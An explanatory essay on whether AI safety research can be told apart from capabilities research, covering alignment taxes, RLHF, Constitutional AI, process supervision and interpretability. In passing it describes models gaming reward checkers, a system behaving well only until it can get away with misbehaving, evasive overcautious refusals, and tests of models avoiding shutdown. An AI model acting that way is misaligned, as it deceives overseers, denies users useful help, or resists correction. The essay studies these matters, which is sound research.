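# Is there a clear boundary between AI safety research and AI capabilities research, and why does it matter for governance?

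## What do "safety research" and "capabilities research" mean?

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems cause, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals nobody intended. AI capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. Companies and funders often treat the two as separate activities with their own staff and budgets. But a lot of research does both, and people in the field disagree about how to classify it.

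Safety and capabilities researchers both usually work on large language models, the kind of model that runs a chatbot. A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers feed it enormous amounts of text, have it predict each next fragment, and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it sample answers, reward it for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or reward it for correct solutions to maths and coding problems. Running the finished model is called inference. Training, running and experimenting on models all require computing power, known as compute.

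Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the AI company's strategy, names training data, computation and better algorithms as the main ingredients of predictable progress. Capabilities researchers work on all of these, and so do safety researchers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe safety projects at every stage. Some researchers filter hateful or dangerous text out of the pretraining data, some use RLHF in further training, and some screen the model's inputs and outputs after its public release. A project's stage therefore does not show whether it is safety or capabilities research.

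### Aim, property and effect

A method that makes a model state fewer falsehoods, for example, could be classified by the researcher's aim, by the property of the system it improves, or by its effect on the world.

If research is classified by its aim, the same code can be safety research when written by someone worried about misinformation and capabilities research when written by an engineer who wants a search product that customers will pay for. An advantage of this approach is that people can ask about a project's aim before it has any results. But a safety aim is easy to claim, and the field uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety.

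Classifying research by the property it improves instead means asking which part of truthfulness changed. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) splits truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Because accuracy is an ordinary capability, the paper advises anyone who wants a clear gain in safety to work on the other two. By this standard, teaching a model more facts counts as capabilities research and getting it to admit ignorance counts as safety research, even though both reduce the number of falsehoods it produces.

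Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes alignment research from mainstream AI research by what researchers have to demonstrate. Mainstream research shows that a system can do something and reports how well it does on average. Alignment research, which tries to get a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, has to show that the system will not do something, even under adversarial pressure, and has to put a bound on the worst case. If a system scores 99.9% on a truthfulness test, for example, the safety claim concerns the other 0.1%. This standard works better as a demand on researchers than as a way to classify their current work, because it might exclude half of the alignment literature. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found worst-case or adversarial results in only four, and an independent check of the central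 claim in none, though ten papers and a single coder give rough shares at best.

Most people ultimately care about the research's effect on the world, which is also the hardest to know. A model that produces fewer false statements misleads fewer people, but it is also a better product and may bring in money for a larger and riskier successor. Nobody knows when the work begins which of these effects will matter more.

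The idea of judging research by its effect on overall risk came from a wider debate about technology. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that bans on commercially attractive technologies tend to fail, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He concluded that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (2022) made this a principle for research funders and regulators, citing the early push for low-emission energy as a precedent. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the argument under a new name and judges that it is "sometimes viable"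 to foresee a technology's impact and also to change its timing.

Nielsen is less sure that anyone can tell which technologies qualify. The owner of a missile shield has less to fear from retaliation and so may strike first, even though the shield looks defensive. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth speeding up, because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would put it on that list today. This is a practical worry, since funders increasingly pay for work because they believe it qualifies.

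### Two numbers and a baseline

In AI, differential progress means progress that improves safety more than it improves capabilities, compared with what would have happened anyway. To demonstrate it, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method changes both a safety score and a proxy for general capabilities. General capabilities are broad abilities, such as reasoning and coding, that tend to rise together as models improve. Their 2022 proxies include image recognition accuracy and Atari game scores. If a safety method raises the capabilities proxy as a side effect, the increase is called a capability externality.

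*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increased the strength of alignment in two small open models and compared their test scores before and after.

| Model | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 54.29 → 61.07 | 57.01 → 54.74 | 59.78 → 60.01 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 56.37 → 61.05 | 82.22 → 65.50 | 71.39 → 69.31 |

Qwen gained under 5 points in truthfulness and lost almost 17 in maths, while Llama gained nearly 7 and lost about 2. But on a test of broad knowledge, Llama improved slightly, so whether a model's measured capabilities rise or fall can depend on the choice of test.

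The lost maths points are an alignment tax, the performance or money that developers give up to make a system safer. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, separates lost performance from the cost of development (staff time, compute, payments for human feedback) and from delay before release. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the performance part as any drop in the model's reasoning score after safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports such a loss in models trained to reason at length. The reasoning training made them less safe, and later safety training restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability.

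Leike worries that companies in a competitive market will not adopt a method with a heavy tax. One response, which the EA Forum credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, is to get developers to accept the tax through persuasion or coordination. Another is to reduce the tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to the ordinary pretraining mix, needs no new algorithm, and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

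When a safety method also improves performance, its tax is negative, and developers have a commercial reason to adopt it. If the improvement is in general abilities, it is also a capability externality. Safety researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same improvement is the method's best selling point or a reason to keep it quiet.

Hendrycks and Mazeika write of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", "so to speak", and they are right to hedge because a literal ratio can mislead. Dividing Llama's truthfulness gain by its change in maths gives 6.78 / −2.27, or about −3. The ratio would also be −3 for a method that made the model less truthful and better at maths in the same proportion, and it would be undefined for a method that left maths unchanged. Reporting both numbers avoids these problems.

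A project's results should be compared with what the field would have done without it. Some safety scores rise as models improve, even without work aimed at safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the accuracy of image classifiers against their skill at anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike the training data), and the two rise together. Someone who only builds a more accurate classifier therefore also improves anomaly detection, but hasn't made the model safer than it would have been by default.

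A project's contribution to safety is ΔS − ΔS₀, where ΔS is the gain with the project and ΔS₀ is the gain that would have come by the same date without it. Its contribution to capabilities is ΔC − ΔC₀, defined the same way. For example, safety scores might rise by 6 points and capability scores by 3. If other researchers would have supplied 5 of the safety points and none of the capability points, the project added 1 point of safety and 3 of capabilities, and it looks like capabilities research labeled as safety research. If they would have supplied all 3 capability points and none of the safety points, it added 6 points of safety and none of capabilities, even though the laboratory results are identical. Nobody can observe ΔS₀ or ΔC₀, so every claim of differential progress includes a guess about what other people would have done.

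Hendrycks and Mazeika also drew up a questionnaire for researchers to apply to their own papers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, answers similar questions. When asked how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, it expresses the hope of making RLHF more capable, which would help with hard-to-specify tasks such as alignment research. It then concedes that better reward modelling (teaching a system to predict what people will approve of) may hasten the arrival of dangerous AI.

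### How wide is the field?

Definitions of AI safety differ in what they include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer the broadest of the usual ones, which defines the field by its aim. A project belongs to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. They contrast this with two narrower views. One restricts the field to catastrophes from future systems, which excludes most work on bias, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of private power. The other treats the field as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes theoretical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, as well as governance proposals such as licensing.

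Their case rests partly on the harms having a common cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its pretraining text contained such things. They also argue that a field will prevent more harm by judging every project on the harm it prevents than by ruling some projects out beforehand. One objection is that work on catastrophes would then get less attention. They reply that it would get as much as it merited, though they suspect it would not rank above other work. That suspicion depends on how they weigh different risks, so someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely can accept their definition and still reject their priorities.

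AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the ethics community, which studies existing harms such as bias.

The broad definition is less useful for separating safety research from capabilities research. It excludes some work, such as research on whether a government may legitimately use AI to exercise power, or on how AI could help people flourish. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several fields at once. They would therefore count a method for making a model more truthful as safety research if its aim is protective, no matter how much it also adds to the model's capabilities.

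### From a list of problems to a staff chart

Early technical safety researchers did not treat their work as opposed to capabilities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour, and illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. The paper presented solutions as part of building "increasingly useful" systems, and a robot that keeps its wet mop out of the electrical socket is both safer and better at cleaning.

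Within a few years, OpenAI was using the distinction to describe its own work. Clark (2018), testifying to the US Congress for the company, said that much of OpenAI's research pushed the frontiers of AI capabilities, and listed safety separately among its contributions. OpenAI (2019) reported that it had about 100 people working in three areas: capabilities, safety and policy.

Safety and capabilities research were already hard to separate in Anthropic's 2023 scheme. It had three categories: capabilities; "alignment capabilities", which covered new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which tested whether models were really aligned. Anthropic put RLHF in the middle category, insisted that it was safety research, and placed some of its work on honesty on the border with alignment science. By 2026 the company listed separate teams for alignment,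 interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), stress-testing and societal impacts.

A company can tolerate a blurred category because it only has to assign staff to teams. Other decisions depend more on the boundary. Funders have to choose what to fund, usually from a proposal that gives them only a stated aim and a forecast. Researchers and their employers have to choose what to publish, and Anthropic says it generally withholds its capabilities work. A government that wanted to slow capabilities research but not safety research would have to define what it was restricting in terms an inspector could apply to a company with a strong incentive to call its work safety research.

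## Did training on human feedback make AI safer, more capable, or both?

Training on human feedback, or RLHF, is the most cited case of safety research that also made AI more capable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Someone has to write the formula for that reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, where a simple formula might roughly describe the task and still reward unwanted behaviour. They linked this problem to the worry that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives, and proposed learning the reward from people's judgements instead.

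"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also gave a capabilities motive: systems that could learn goals without a formula would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a system playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and picked the clip they liked better. The systems learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1% of what they did. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula. On a few tasks, training on human judgements even worked better than training on the task's real reward, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress.

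### How RLHF works

OpenAI researchers later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting models InstructGPT. The researchers first had contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

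Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used these to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will prefer, in the same way that the difference between two chess ratings predicts who will win:

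P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and r_l is the score of the other. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. It then predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. Training changes the scores more when the loss is larger, so the reward model learns most from the comparisons it got wrong.

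In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only a rough copy of the contractors' taste, though, and a language model that chases its scores too hard will find answers that score well and that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

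reward = r − β log(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability that the model now gives this answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, an answer that scores 3.0 but has become 20 times as likely as before drops to 2.4 after the penalty, below an answer that scores 2.5 and whose probability hasn't changed.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

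The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Most of the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, many of whom had written them for early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results barely changed when Ouyang and colleagues used prompts written for GPT-3.

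Some of the improvement was in safety. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and when asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The contractors who judged answers for training had put helpfulness first, so the model learned to do what users asked, even when the request was harmful.

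RLHF also made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the last step, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. In that study, the best remedy still left a slight loss.

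Judged by these benchmarks, RLHF is safety research with a small alignment tax, but customers would have seen it as a capability improvement. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could presumably have written one too, since the two models share almost all of their training, but a user could not easily get it to. Benchmarks of general capabilities mostly don't measure this kind of gain, even though people pay for it. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, an argument a capabilities team could also have used to request funding.

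### Christiano's defence

In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF. Its success made many people in AI safety wonder whether RLHF research had been a mistake. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

In arguing for the benefits, he says that before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it later. He expected many problems, because people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But the proposals for dealing with these problems, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also train a model on expensive judgements, so someone had to get basic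 training on human feedback working first.

On the downsides, Christiano argued that RLHF had added little to revenue so far, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, followed by a more abrupt jump. His estimate, which he called a wild guess, was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

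The most detailed reply came from a critic in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, who had argued for years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive or controversial things, and RLHF gave companies finer control over what a chatbot would say. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. When analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of launch, the critic raised the estimate of its impact by another 50%.

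Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but accepted it once he learned that the critic put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought human-level AI closer by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, reasoning that the new money would go more directly into advanced AI. If RLHF deserves half the credit, the critic's guess implies that it brought human-level AI closer by four to eight weeks.

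Both sides are guessing, and their estimates are closer together than the tone of the exchange suggests. The critic also worries that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, two companies the critic considered less careful than the leading AI companies of the time, and that regulation could become harder as more companies have a stake in AI. These effects are harder to express in weeks, and Christiano's estimate of a few days leaves them out. Nielsen goes further than the critic and argues that practical alignment work in general speeds up AI by making it more attractive to customers and investors.

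### Would others have done it anyway?

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues say their 2017 algorithm follows the same approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks and much harder tasks. Other groups were also trying to make language models follow instructions, and in 2021 two of them released FLAN and T0, collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on these collections, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models almost 80% of the time. So people without a safety motive were already working towards the same goal, but with a method that served customers less well.

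The critic pointed out that no other capabilities-focused company had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done it regardless. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, so his example was poor evidence of what others would have done.

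A comparison of two OpenAI models gives only limited evidence of how much would have been lost without RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen tests in which the successor was only modestly better. But both models learned from human ratings, so these tests compared two ways of using human feedback, not training with and without it. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that the two models may also have differed in their other training data.

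The other comparison is with Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which soon became notorious for hostile replies. Relying on an outsider's guess about its training, the critic believed that Microsoft had built Sydney without RLHF, and took the result as proof that the alternatives did not produce a sellable product. Someone else objected that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of them used RLHF.

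It seems likely that someone would have applied RLHF to language models within a few years, and that chatbots would have been noticeably harder to sell in the meantime. This supports Christiano's defence less than it first appears to, because if others would soon have supplied the capabilities, the same method would have supplied most of the safety too. One commenter concluded that the work was therefore neutral at best. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a great deal, and that most scientific contributions consist of doing so. He is right, but the commercial boost also came sooner, so judging the work requires knowing what safety researchers did with the extra time.

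Christiano found the most convincing argument against his work on RLHF to be that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected techniques such as debate to become useful on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on methods suited to smaller models in the meantime.

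### Replacing the human raters

One follow-up that did work was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed to deal with a side effect of RLHF. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned to dodge difficult questions because contractors rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Such evasiveness can make an assistant harmless but useless, as when it answers everything with "I don't know". In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They also wanted to find out whether AI could help supervise other AI, since people may be unable to check the work of systems that outperform them.

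The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain English. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, then criticised its answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, often several times with different principles. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced the human judgements of harm in the RLHF procedure, while people continued to judge helpfulness.

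With ordinary RLHF, models had become less helpful as they became less harmful. Models trained on AI feedback were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Part of their advantage may come from the scoring, since Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, though that instruction matches what the researchers wanted from an assistant.

Constitutional AI can reasonably be called safety research. It was designed to reduce harm, it measured harm directly, and it put the training goals in a list that anyone can read. But the procedure works for any quality a model can recognise in an answer. A developer who replaces the principles about harm with principles about clear prose or working code can improve those instead, without paying for the tens of thousands of human labels that RLHF typically needs. The method also works better with more capable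 models, because they are better at recognising harm. A company that relies on it for safety therefore has a safety reason to want more capable models.

### Rewarding each step

Safety researchers also worried about rewarding a model only for its final answer. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and in the worst case it learns to exploit whatever is checking the answer. The alternative is process supervision, which gives feedback on every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested process supervision at OpenAI on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems.

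Contractors read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score a whole solution. A solution with three steps at 0.8 scores 0.51, while one with two steps at 0.9 and one at 0.5 scores 0.41, so a single weak step can greatly lower a solution's score. To answer a test problem, GPT-4 wrote many solutions and the reward model picked the best.

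A reward model trained with feedback on each reasoning step, known as process supervision, solved 78.2% of a representative sample of 500 problems, well ahead of one trained only on final answers. On recent science and maths exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves both alignment and performance, but said it was unknown whether the result would hold outside maths.

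"Let's Verify Step by Step" argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, but the experiment measured maths performance and did not test whether the method made any model safer. The researchers also did not use the new reward model to train GPT-4. The experiment therefore showed a gain in capabilities, while the gain in safety was plausible but untested.

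Later research kept the step-by-step scores but often replaced the human labelers with automatic methods. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, Math-Shepherd. From each point in a solution, a model writes several continuations, and the step's score is the fraction that reach the known answer. If six out of eight do, the step gets 0.75. This is much cheaper than paying contractors. But the safety argument for process supervision depended on people approving of the reasoning, and Math-Shepherd rewards a step for leading to the right answer whether or not a person would approve of it.

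### What alignment training costs now

Recent measurements of the alignment tax mostly concern reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* mainly tested s1.1, a model with 32 billion parameters. Reasoning training had raised its average score on three maths and science tests from 41% to 63%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully from 17% to 60%. The researchers then trained it on 1,000 safety examples, using either short, blunt refusals or safe answers with long reasoning.

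For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of these models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. All the models then had the same further training. In the safety test, the models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

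| Safety training | Harmful answers or misaligned choices | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusals (*Safety Tax*) | 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4 → 32.5 |
| Safe answers with reasoning (*Safety Tax*) | 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4 → 56.3 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI (*Alignment Pretraining*) | 34% → 9% | 49 → 45 |

The two studies used different tests, so their rows are not directly comparable. Within *Safety Tax*, the safer model was clearly the weaker one, and training on blunt refusals removed more capability than the reasoning training had added. Those refusals came with a short, fixed chain of thought, so the training probably taught the model to stop reasoning as well as to refuse. The loss also varied between models. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on a science test after training on the reasoned answers, but it became only slightly safer, and a third model lost eight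 points without becoming safer at all.

The 4-point loss in *Alignment Pretraining* is small but uneven. Scores for following instructions did not change, while scores on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the average loss was 2 points and most of the safety benefit remained. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance. They also measured safety by having the model pick the better of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

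Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train for safety and reasoning together. At each step they compute the change to the parameters that would most improve safety and the change that would most improve reasoning. When the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

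new safety change = s − (s·r / |r|²) r, whenever s·r < 0

If the safety change s is (3, −1) and the reasoning change r is (0, 2), s becomes (3, 0), which still improves safety but no longer opposes the reasoning change. On models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report better safety, fewer needless refusals and no loss of general reasoning.

The method rewards the model for solving maths, coding and other reasoning problems throughout safety training. Developers also make reasoning models more capable this way. The most efficient way to avoid the alignment tax may therefore be to do some capabilities training in the same run and on the same chips.

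## Do interpretability and safety testing help build stronger models?

Training on human feedback changes a model, so it unsurprisingly affected both safety and capabilities. Interpretability researchers and safety testers mostly study how a model works or what it can do without changing it. But people who want to build a more capable model can also use their findings.

### What an induction head does

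Most large language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, attention searches the earlier tokens for any that help predict what comes next. The model runs many of these searches in parallel, each in a component called an attention head.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type of head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word. It relies on a second head in an earlier layer of the network:

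1. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" now carries the information that it came after "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a token that came after "cat", and finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" into the prediction.

The same steps work on made-up words. If "blick dax" appears in a text and "blick" appears again later, the model is more likely to predict "dax" next, even if it never saw either word in training.

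Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic suspected that induction heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Users rely on this ability when they show a chatbot two examples and ask for a third. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, models with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same principle.

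Olsson and colleagues did this work for safety reasons. In-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long conversation, and an ability that appears abruptly during training could be dangerous. They hoped that studying one such change closely would help with others.

### H3 and Hyena

Transformers use attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by carrying a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues used two toy tasks to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

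Fu and colleagues chose two tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that such tasks test skills that account for most in-context learning. In the first, named after the induction head, the model sees a string such as "a b c d e ⊢ f g h i … x y z ⊢" and must give the letter that followed the first ⊢, which is f. In the second, associative recall, the model sees letters paired with numbers and must give the number paired with the final letter. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

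The existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to add the missing abilities. It has one memory for the last few tokens and another that lasts for the whole text. It multiplies signals together to control what it stores and releases. In the second string, H3 can store the 2 because an "a" came just before it, and release the 2 when "a" appears again.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
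|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. H3's perplexity was almost as low as the transformer's, and a hybrid with two attention layers had lower perplexity than the transformer. Hybrid models also generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

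Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 into a design that needed no attention. The paper described its test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and added harder versions with longer texts and larger vocabularies. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, a Hyena layer ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised attention layer.

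Interpretability gave these designers an easy test and a reason to trust it, but their own results suggest that its contribution was modest. Associative recall, which Fu and colleagues credit to a different source, also exposed the weakness of the older designs, though less starkly. The induction task was a rough guide to language ability, since Gated State Spaces scored barely above chance on it but still beat S4D on web text. With two attention layers added, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid, so most of the hybrid's lead over the transformer probably came from mixing the two kinds of layer. Much of the speed came from FlashConv, which runs state space models efficiently on existing chips and had nothing to do with interpretability.

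Later models built on these designs. In 2023, Tri Dao, who co-led the H3 work, and Albert Gu built Mamba, which simplified the H3 layer. They tested it on an induction task too. Evo, a 2024 model of DNA, combined Hyena layers with attention. Researchers were still writing induction tests in 2026, including *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, which cites H3. It is hard to know whether any of this work influenced the most capable chatbots, because the leading companies mostly keep their architectures secret. Without the work on induction heads, someone would probably have found similar designs a little later.

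### Interpretability inside the training process

Some researchers now use interpretability tools to control what a model learns. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a technique from 2025, blocks a chosen concept inside the model during training so that the model does not learn to rely on it. The interpretability company Goodfire wants to extend this kind of control much further. It raised $150 million in early 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with its founders.

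Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire can split each training update into parts with labels such as "maths" and "pirate speech", and wants to let developers keep one and reject the other. It expects this to bring training closer to what developers intend. It also expects models to learn from fewer examples, which would be a capabilities gain whatever the motive.

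In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea at Goodfire. They wanted Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to make up fewer facts. They mainly used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe found the factual claims in an answer, and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely. The probes were trained on the judgments of a larger model with web search, but cost about 90 times less to run than that model.

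The complete system made up 58% fewer facts, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors before any correction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which improved the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Much of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the probes running after training.

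Prasad and colleagues present hallucination as a test case for a general method. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and coding, and they propose using probes to supply rewards for tasks where it can't. If the method also worked for scientific judgement or long-term planning, it would remove one of the main obstacles to more capable models, though so far they have shown it for only one behaviour in one fairly small model. Researchers who compare only safety and benchmark scores would miss this possibility and classify the hallucination result as a safety gain with no capability externality.

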